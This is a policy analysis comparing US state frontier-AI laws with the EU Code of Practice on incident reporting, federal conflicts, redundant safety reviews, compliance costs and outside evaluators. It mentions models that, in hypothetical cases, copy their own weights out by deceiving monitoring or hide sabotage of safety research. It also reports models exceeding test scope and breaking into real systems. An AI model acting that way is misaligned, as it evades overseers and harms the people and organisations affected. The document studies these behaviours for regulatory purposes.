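If the developer sent every report by 11:00 on Thursday, it would meet all the initial deadlines. It could send every authority the same text if that text contained the EU's seven items, explained why the theft is a critical safety incident under state law, and stated whether the incident involved internal use. It would still have to file separately with each authority, but this duplication adds little work once the developer has written the report.

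Only the EU has set a timetable for further reports. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days that includes a root cause analysis. The states allow a developer to amend its first report but do not require it to. New York may require more later, because its office can make rules on the information developers must provide after an incident.

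Reporting everything on Thursday also has a drawback, because the developer may be wrong about the link to the hospital. Under the Code, the developer can record what it does not yet know, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal questions whether that principle will hold in practice. The state statutes give no such assurance. A developer that expects the patient's family to sue will word its first report carefully, which may make it less useful to the authorities.

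### Events that only some regulators must hear about

Differing definitions of a reportable event cause more trouble than duplicate reporting, because the same event can require a report in one jurisdiction but not in another. Once the developer knows that an event is reportable to another authority, copying the report is easy.

| Event | Three states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
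| A model copies its own weights out of the company by deceiving the monitoring system, and nobody is hurt | Report, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Report within 5 days |
| A model hides its sabotage of safety research from the monitoring system, but staff catch it before any harm | Report, on the same condition | Probably no report |
| An attack with a model permanently disables part of a power grid, costing $200 million, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report within 2 days |
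| A hiring tool built on a model breaks EU anti-discrimination law | No report | Report within 15 days |

The states' list covers some incidents that the EU's list probably does not, such as the hidden sabotage. The state laws make deception by a model reportable in its own right, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The Code would probably treat the same event as a near miss. The signatory would have to consider it in its risk assessment and perhaps update its Model Report, but would not have to file an incident report.

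The states' treatment of theft is harder to defend. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so a warning is most useful before anyone has used them, but the state laws do not require one at that stage. The whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft that damages property, but that definition only helps to determine which employees the provisions protect. A developer can report a theft voluntarily. If it does not, the AI Office in Brussels may learn that hackers have taken a Californian company's model while California's Office of Emergency Services does not.

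### How much the differences matter

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template, and almost every important definition in them is the same. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the legislature's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and later amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A large developer can use one framework across the country and report safety incidents in every state within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. US and European rules also partly agree. CSIS found that safety frameworks, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation recur in all the US and international schemes it compared.

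But the difference in deadlines was deliberate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's approach, which allows 15 days to report and imposes no duty until an incident has definitely occurred. Legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the lower standard of certainty, and they may not readily give these up for the sake of uniformity.

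Even if it adopts the strictest deadline, the developer must still decide when its belief became reasonable. Its lawyers must do this during an emergency, and the attorneys general of New York and Illinois could later disagree with them and with each other. Both states allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The laws may also diverge, since New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, which the legislature would have to pass.

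The extra filings required by differing state laws are a minor expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers have better reason to complain that it is unclear what starts each reporting period, though a shared definition would remove most of that uncertainty. State and EU rules differ much more than the state laws differ from one another, because they diverge on which risks a developer must study and how much evidence it must hand over.

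### Wider EU risk categories

A developer can meet all these differing requirements at once. Conflicts are more likely when a federal order or contract also applies, or when the EU requires a safeguard that a US rule forbids.

The EU's longer list of risks makes its rule stricter but does not by itself create a conflict, because a developer that tests Rowan for manipulation breaks no state law. A conflict would arise if a US rule banned a safeguard that the developer needed to satisfy the EU. The nearest example is an executive order of July 2025 that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency objected to a safeguard against manipulation, the developer could sell that agency a version of Rowan without the safeguard and keep it in the European version.

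The developer might still have to tell the AI Office about the federal version. The Code generally treats all the versions that together make up a model's systemic risk as one model, including versions with few or no safeguards. Selling a separate version avoids the conflict but may therefore add to the EU risk assessment.

### Federal contracts

Section 5(d) of SB 53 lifts the Act's duties to the extent that they "strictly" conflict with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. Suppose a Defense Department contract requires the developer to keep silent for 30 days about any incident involving the department's copy of Rowan. The developer then loses control of that copy, which damages equipment and injures a technician. The developer cannot both keep silent for 30 days and report to California within 15, so the state duty does not apply, presumably until the 30 days are over.

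New York's text has no such clause, and neither do the operative sections of the Illinois Act. The developer must report to both states within 72 hours, but the contract forbids it to do so. All three states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but the developer must still report a loss of control that causes injury, whether or not it meets that definition.

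Under the set test this is a conflict, unless federal law displaces the two state duties. A contract is not itself a federal law, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that federal interests could displace liability under state law for a military helicopter design that the government had approved. The developer could ask a court to extend that reasoning to reporting duties. Its argument would be stronger if the information were classified, because federal criminal law would then forbid the disclosure. The developer could have avoided the problem by negotiating an exception for state incident reports before it signed the contract.

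California's exemption has limits too. SB 53 does not define "strictly", but the word suggests that the exemption applies only when the developer cannot comply with both the contract and the Act. A term requiring the developer to consult an agency before reporting would not qualify if the consultation could finish within 15 days. The contract must also be between the government and the developer. If the Defense Department bought access to Rowan through a cloud company, the exemption would not cover a secrecy term in the developer's contract with that company.

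The effect of testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is less clear. Even if a confidentiality term in such an agreement does not count as federal law under the redaction clause, section 5(d) could excuse the developer from publishing the information the term covers, provided the agreement is legally a contract. Developers and federal testers could therefore agree to terms that narrow California's law, but only where a developer cannot comply with both the terms and the law.

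### Secrecy orders, export restrictions and the EU

A federal secrecy order seldom conflicts with the states' publication duties, because New York and Illinois copied California's redaction clause. The clause does not cover incident reports, but these require only a few basic facts, so a developer could usually file one without revealing classified details. An order that barred the developer from disclosing that an incident had happened would conflict with the state reporting duties, and would override them if it had the force of federal law.

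The Code has different redaction rules for its two main kinds of report. A signatory may remove information from a Model Report if national security laws that apply to it require this, which can include US laws. In an incident report, it may remove only what other EU law requires it to withhold. Suppose a binding US order forbids the developer to tell foreigners how the hackers got past Rowan's security. The developer could leave this out of the Model Report, but the initial incident report must describe the chain of events. The Code is voluntary, so departing from it does not automatically breach the AI Act. The developer would still have to convince the AI Office that an incomplete report met its Article 55 duty to provide the relevant information.

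An export restriction could cause a more direct conflict over access to the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Suppose Rowan has been on the European market for six months when the Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using it, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Commission then asks for access so its staff can evaluate the model. Granting access would break the US order, while refusing would risk an EU fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

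Even if the developer withdrew Rowan from Europe, the Commission could still ask whether it had complied while the model was on sale there. Under *Mensing*, an export licence would solve the problem only once the Commerce Department had granted it.

The Commission may be able to avoid the conflict. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and an order limited to foreign nationals would not stop a US citizen from doing the work in the United States. The expert might need a licence to send Brussels results that contained controlled technology. The Commission could also start by asking for documents that the US order does not cover. If it insisted on access for its own staff, the developer could not obey both governments.

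The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests models by agreement with developers. If a US order barred the institute's staff from a developer's models, the developer would lose a capable evaluator but would not be fined for refusing access.

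## When a second review adds safety and what it costs

When rules require several examiners to review the same model, each may notice what the others missed. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, describes a qualified defence of duplicated government programmes, in which a second programme serves as a failsafe when the stakes are high and the two are unlikely to fail together. He reports that most academic writing on such programmes treats them as waste. He attributes most of the duplication to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, which he says create it "by accident rather than by design". If he is right, nobody designed the existing overlaps to act as independent checks, and some may not work that way.

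### Landau's case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic defence of duplication in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". It opens with an airliner whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder because other controls could replace it. Landau thought government agencies should have similar backups.

Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1950s how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) describes the method as feeding the same data to several machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. Landau concluded that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). If one review misses 10% of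 dangerous models, two independent reviews both miss 1%, and three all miss 0.1%. Landau also argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors (Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

Applied to frontier AI, the argument depends on four premises:

- Reviewers make mistakes.
- Their mistakes are at least partly independent.
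- Adding a reviewer does not make the others much worse.
- Somebody acts on what the extra reviewer finds.

Reviewers clearly make mistakes, though the other premises are less certain. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Government testers miss things too. Amazon researchers got around the Fable 5 safeguards that US and UK officials had helped test.

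### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of dangerous models. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same models. The share of dangerous models that both miss is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second is the extra share missed because of shared mistakes. The table uses *m* = 10% and assumes that each reviewer also wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, with the same correlation.

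| Correlation *r* | Chance that the second reviewer misses a danger the first missed | Dangerous models that both miss | Safe models refused if both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured *m* or *r* for reviewers of frontier models. But in this example, a second reviewer's independence can matter more than its skill. A second reviewer that misses 40% of dangers, independently of the first, brings the joint miss rate down to 4%. One that misses only 10%, but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, brings it down to only 5.5%.

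Engineers have learned not to assume that backups fail independently. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because both had produced a number too big to handle, and the rocket broke up. Downer cites experiments in which backups of a different design were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would have been. Engineers can also give each backup a different source of information, as on some aircraft, which measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS.

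For a frontier model, the equivalent is for one examiner to read the developer's risk report, a second to test the model with its filters off, and a third to inspect the company's internal logs. If two examiners rely on the same developer report, the second adds little. Officials in California, New York and Illinois will read nearly identical transparency reports on each new model. If the developer never noticed a danger or left it out of the report, all three states will probably miss it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The annual audit that Illinois requires from 2028 could add more if the auditor examines records the developer did not select.

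Examiners who gather their own evidence may still use the same methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. If so, two agencies that used the same benchmark would both be misled.

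Examiners may also share a background. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the field's independence. An evaluator's sympathies do not make its findings wrong, but evaluators who trained together may overlook the same dangers, just as Downer notes that engineers from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs.

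### Safe models wrongly refused

A second reviewer with a veto will also stop some safe models. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. If two independent reviewers each refuse 10% of safe models and both must approve, together they refuse 19%.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A single reviewer lets through 2 dangerous models and refuses 98 safe ones. An independent second reviewer reduces dangerous releases to an average of 0.2 but raises wrongful refusals to 186. The second reviewer therefore stops 1.8 more dangerous models and 88 more safe ones, or 49 safe models for each dangerous one.

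With a correlation of 0.5, both gains and losses are half as large, so the ratio remains 49 to 1. But the second review takes the developer just as much time and paperwork, even when the reviewer mostly repeats the first one's mistakes and so gives the public less protection.

Whether 49 refusals are too many depends on how serious the danger is. Most refusals would be temporary, because the developer could fix the model or supply better evidence. Delaying 49 releases to stop one dangerous model may be acceptable when the risk is mass casualties, but it would be much harder to justify when the risk is minor fraud.

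A legislature could reduce both kinds of error by sending disagreements to a third reviewer and following the majority, as in von Neumann's design. If three independent reviewers each make mistakes 10% of the time, 2.8% of dangerous models would be released and 2.8% of safe ones refused. Only the 18% of models on which the first two reviewers disagree would need a third review. But more dangerous models would get through than when two reviewers must both approve, 2.8% instead of 1%.

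### Sagan's objections and Bunn's reply

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) challenged the assumption that extra safeguards leave the existing ones unchanged. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, who could disable the other guards. Similarly, each examiner that holds an unreleased model, or a description of how to bypass its safeguards, is another target for thieves.

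Sagan's second reason is social shirking, where each guard does less because they expect the others to make up for it. A government tester may assume that the developer has already run the basic tests, while the developer assumes that the government will catch anything serious. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel protected take more risks. Downer cites the space shuttle Challenger. NASA knew that the O-rings sealing its rocket joints were unreliable but trusted the backup ring behind each one.

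By the formula, two independent reviewers would each have to miss 32% of dangerous models before the pair did as badly as one careful reviewer, who misses 10%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, each would have to miss only 17%. A modest loss of care can therefore cancel the benefit of a second review when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning rather than a proof. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and its effectiveness declined as more guards were added but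 never collapsed. With a 5% reduction, it rose to almost 100%. No public data showed which assumption was right. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

Bunn suggested using mock attacks to collect real data. AI regulators could similarly plant faults in some of the models they give to two reviewers, without saying which. Counting the faults that each reviewer missed, and those that both missed, would give estimates of *m* and *r*. The test would also show whether reviewers work less carefully when they know someone else is checking.

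### What second examiners found in 2026

Several outside examiners found problems in 2026 that developers had missed or had judged differently. Much of this work came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' risk assessments. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

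METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find weak arguments in it but would struggle to find facts the developer left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also supplied extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

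METR also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Through its own security monitoring, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a problem that Anthropic had not reported. In July, the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the model's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

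A second review can also prompt the developer to recheck its own work. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set containing a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Here the prospect of outside review made the developer more careful, the opposite of what Sagan feared.

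These cases show that second examiners sometimes find problems the first missed, but not how often. Reviews that find nothing get less attention, and the developers might have found some of the problems later themselves.

Extra tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, whose setup was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) credits the testing company Irregular with uncovering it, while LBC reports that Irregular's misconfiguration caused it. In the UK tests, the institute deliberately allowed internet access but has since stopped doing so.

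Downer uses aircraft engines to explain how a backup can add risk. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and one working engine is enough to fly. The chance of disaster is then 2.8% for a plane with two engines but 3.9% for one with four, because it has more engines that can explode. Each additional hacking test without safeguards likewise adds a small chance of an accident, so a duplicate test that yields no new information may leave the public worse off.

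Outside findings also do little good if nobody acts on them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The true share without a response is probably lower, because companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. With a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer with a veto would reduce the share of dangerous models released from 10% to 5.5%. If the reviewer could only advise, and the developer acted on half of its additional findings, the share would fall only to 7.75%.

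### What compliance costs

There are no good public estimates of what these rules cost frontier developers. The industry group CCIA objected that mandatory audits would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", but CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) gives no figures. The part of the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 on enforcement and public computing estimates costs to the state, not to developers.

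The estimates that do exist mostly concern other AI rules:

| Source | Rule | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's official assessment, cited in AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* | Automated decision-making | 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year |
| Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* | AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions | Estimates from four language models | $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years |
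| *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* | An earlier version of the RAISE Act | AI-generated, with no named author and marked "unverified" | 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, then 1,200 to 1,600 a year |

Only the last estimate concerns frontier developers, and it is too weak to support a policy decision, but it gives a rough sense of the scale. Even at $1,000 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $2.8 million, less than 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue above which the states' heavier duties apply. The estimate of hours would have to be far too low for legal work and filings to be a major burden on such a company. Much of the cost is also one-off, since lawyers interpret a new law and draft the first framework only once.

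Delayed releases could cost far more. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $5 billion by 10%. A 30-day delay would then cost the developer about $41 million in revenue, though some customers might buy later. Users would also wait for the model's benefits, including its help in finding and fixing security flaws. Fable was offline for almost three weeks in June 2026, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days, but neither company appears to have published the cost. Two 30-day reviews take 30 days if they run at the same time and 60 if the second waits for the first, so the timing of reviews can matter more to the developer than their number.

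A late disagreement between reviewers can be particularly expensive. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, US and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating backup wiring but interpreted them differently. According to Downer, Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process to meet the Europeans' stricter reading, and ended up with two versions of the aircraft.

The harm from diverting safety staff is the hardest to measure. A developer can hire more lawyers to complete forms, but few people can test a model for help with biological weapons or explain the results to a government examiner. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington. Meetings like these may improve both sides' understanding, but preparing the same evidence in several formats mostly takes time from other safety work. Regulators could save some of that time by sharing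 one audit.

If the lost time makes the developer's own review less thorough, the second review adds less safety. Suppose an independent examiner misses 10% of dangerous models, and preparing for the examiner keeps the developer's staff so busy that they miss 20% instead of 10%. Together they miss 2%, rather than the 1% they would miss if the staff were as careful as before.

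## Reliance: one regulator using another's findings

A regulator can use another body's findings about a model instead of repeating every test, and still make its own decision. Drug regulators call this reliance. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines it as one authority giving "significant weight" to another's assessment in reaching its own decision. The relying authority remains responsible for that decision, even if it approves a harmful drug because a foreign regulator missed a side effect.

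The WHO separates reliance from recognition and work-sharing. An authority that recognises another's decision accepts the decision itself, on evidence that meeting the other authority's requirements is enough to meet its own. Authorities that share work divide a task or do it jointly. Suppose an auditor has examined a developer's security for Illinois. New York's regulator would be relying on the audit if it read the report, weighed the evidence and judged for itself whether the developer had complied with New York law. Accepting the auditor's conclusion as final would be closer to recognition. If the two states agreed that Illinois would examine security while New York examined incident handling, they would be sharing work.

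### What a regulator needs before it can rely

Reliance is useful only if the earlier review covered a comparable question. An auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises has not tested whether its model can manipulate people, so the EU's AI Office could not use the audit to assess that risk.

The relying regulator also needs the evidence behind the conclusion. A regulator told only that a model "passed" a biology test does not know how hard the questions were, whether the testers switched off the filters, or how many attempts they made.

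The regulator must then confirm that the product it is reviewing is the one the other body examined. For a drug, it can compare the ingredients, the strength and the factory. For a model, it could compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from the weights. But the hash changes if a single weight changes, and companies often serve customers a compressed copy that behaves almost identically to the original. The hash also doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model. The regulator would need a list of those, and a rule about which changes require a new test.

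A review of a document can also become outdated when the document is revised. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised another update if the revised report contained anything else that materially affected its opinion.

A regulator that relies on another's findings must be free to reach a different view, and it needs staff who can tell when it should. If it simply adopts the earlier conclusion, it will repeat any mistakes in it. It can keep some independence by using the other regulator's evidence but making its own judgement.

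### The outside reviews a large developer may owe

By 2028 a large developer could have to undergo outside reviews under Illinois law, the White House Accord and the EU's Code of Practice. The FRONTIER Act would add two more reviews if Congress passed it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that asks companies for four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called these voluntary commitments morally binding.

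The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

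| Review | Question for the reviewer | Timing | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Did the developer comply with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency? | Yearly from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Accord auditor | Do the company's controls work? | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | A committee of the company's board |
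| EU Code, external evaluation | What systemic risks does this model pose? | For each covered model, with exceptions | The AI Office, with the Model Report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Did the developer follow its framework? | Yearly | The public and the government, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? | At least every six months | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |

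The Code normally requires external evaluation, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the signatory looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and could not find one. The verifier in the FRONTIER Act would examine only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The compliance audit would apply from lower thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending.

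### "Did you follow your framework?" and "Is the framework adequate?"

Suppose a developer's framework allows its filter to miss up to 5% of requests for help with biological weapons, and a test in June finds that the filter misses 4%. A compliance auditor would record that the developer kept this commitment, but the test would not show whether 5% was a safe limit. At a 4% miss rate, 400 of every 10,000 such requests would get through.

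The verifier in the FRONTIER Act would have to address that problem. Under the bill's standard, the developer must have reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The verifier could take the 4% from the auditor. It would also need to estimate how much harm the 400 answers could do and how valuable the model is, and an auditor has no reason to collect evidence on either.

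The Accord's auditor could use the June test too, after checking the method, because the miss rate is direct evidence of whether a control works. The test would be less useful to an external evaluator under the EU Code, who has to examine the model's own abilities, including any ability to manipulate people. A test of one filter against one kind of request covers little of that.

The developer could still assemble a single file for all the reviewers. It might contain the June results and test method, records of who approved each release, security logs, the incident register and notes of interviews with staff. Each reviewer would use the file to answer its own question. This would avoid the most duplicated work on facts about the company, such as who can copy the weights, because every reviewer needs these facts and they change little from one model to the next.

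Compliance findings are also more useful to a verifier judging whether a framework is adequate than adequacy findings are to a compliance auditor. The verifier needs to know whether staff carry out the safeguards, because even a good procedure gives no protection if everyone ignores it. But the auditor learns little from a verifier's opinion that the framework is too weak, because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework.

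### How far one report could serve Illinois and Congress

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois. Both laws list the same seven items for the auditor's report, including material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, and the lead auditor's signature. Both require the developer to publish the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could use one report for both laws, provided the auditor accounted for two differences.

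The Illinois audit is broader. Under the General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section, which covers the developer's framework, its reports on new models, its summaries of risk from internal use, and the truth of its public statements about catastrophic risk. An audit limited to whether the developer followed its framework would not cover most of these.

The U.S. House bill would give the federal auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, whereas Illinois mentions only "materials". An auditor who read documents but never interviewed an engineer might therefore satisfy Illinois but not the federal requirement. A developer that wants one audit to serve both purposes should give the auditor the wider federal access from the start.

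The FRONTIER Act would also require two assessments of whether a developer conformed to its framework. The verifier must judge whether the framework is adequate, but the developer's summary of the verifier's findings must also include a determination of conformance. The annual auditor makes the same determination, and the bill makes the duties of very large developers cumulative. The sections on audits and verification do not forbid one organisation from doing both jobs, although the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would write might. A simpler amendment would let the verifier rely on the latest audit for conformance and check only what had changed since.

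The first Illinois audits may have little to examine. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have only a few weeks of compliance under Illinois law to assess. The auditor could look further back by using the framework the developer already had to follow in California.

### What regulators see of the report

An outside auditor may see more than the regulator that wants to rely on the audit. In Illinois, the auditor reads the unredacted documents, but the developer sends the state a redacted report, and the state's right to request access is subject to the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so the legislature expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. But the audit section gives officials no right to an unredacted report.

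The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about whether the Commerce Department sees the full compliance audit. One clause gives the department access to the audit with redactions, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the department an unredacted copy. The bill is clearer about the verifier. Its report goes directly to the department, which can also demand the supporting materials without redactions. The department could also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate the verifier's findings, so it could rely on the verifier most of the time and still check a result it doubted.

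The bill also requires the verifier to report within seven days if it concludes that new information or a change to a model means an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Illinois auditor has no such duty, so a regulator relying on a March audit in October would have to find out for itself what the developer had changed since.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work on this basis (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic said it cannot publish some safety-relevant information because doing so would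 help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

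OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), describes an agreed scope for each. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's pledge.

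### Whether a regulator could rely on their reports

The job Amodei describes for evaluators overlaps with a compliance audit, since they would check whether the company keeps its commitments. METR's continuing access could also give it better evidence than an annual visit, because it can watch how staff behave when no report is due. A report based on that access could give a regulator in Illinois or New York the most detailed account available of whether a framework operates in practice.

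Redactions are manageable if the evaluator explains what they conceal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers used a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version omits, and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced them. A regulator can learn from these statements whether it is missing something important, but it cannot use them to check the conclusions, so it would still need the removed text if it planned to base a decision on the report. The developer could agree in advance to let the evaluator send regulators an unredacted copy in confidence.

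An agreed scope is harder to work around. If an assessor's agreement covers a model's behaviour but not the security of its weights, a favourable report is no evidence that the weights are secure. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that readers may take such a limited finding as an endorsement of the whole system. She also notes that the Accord does not define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells assurance services and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real, since nothing in the published terms stops a company from hiring the firm that designed its controls to assess them.

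An auditor's business ties to a developer can compromise its independence, regardless of who pays for the review. Illinois lets the developer pay its auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the results, but bars an auditor if either party has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the law does not define. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies, with about 30,000 Accenture staff due to receive training. A court might or might not call that a financial interest in Anthropic, but a regulator would have good reason to give less weight to a favourable report from a partner with such a large commercial stake in the product.

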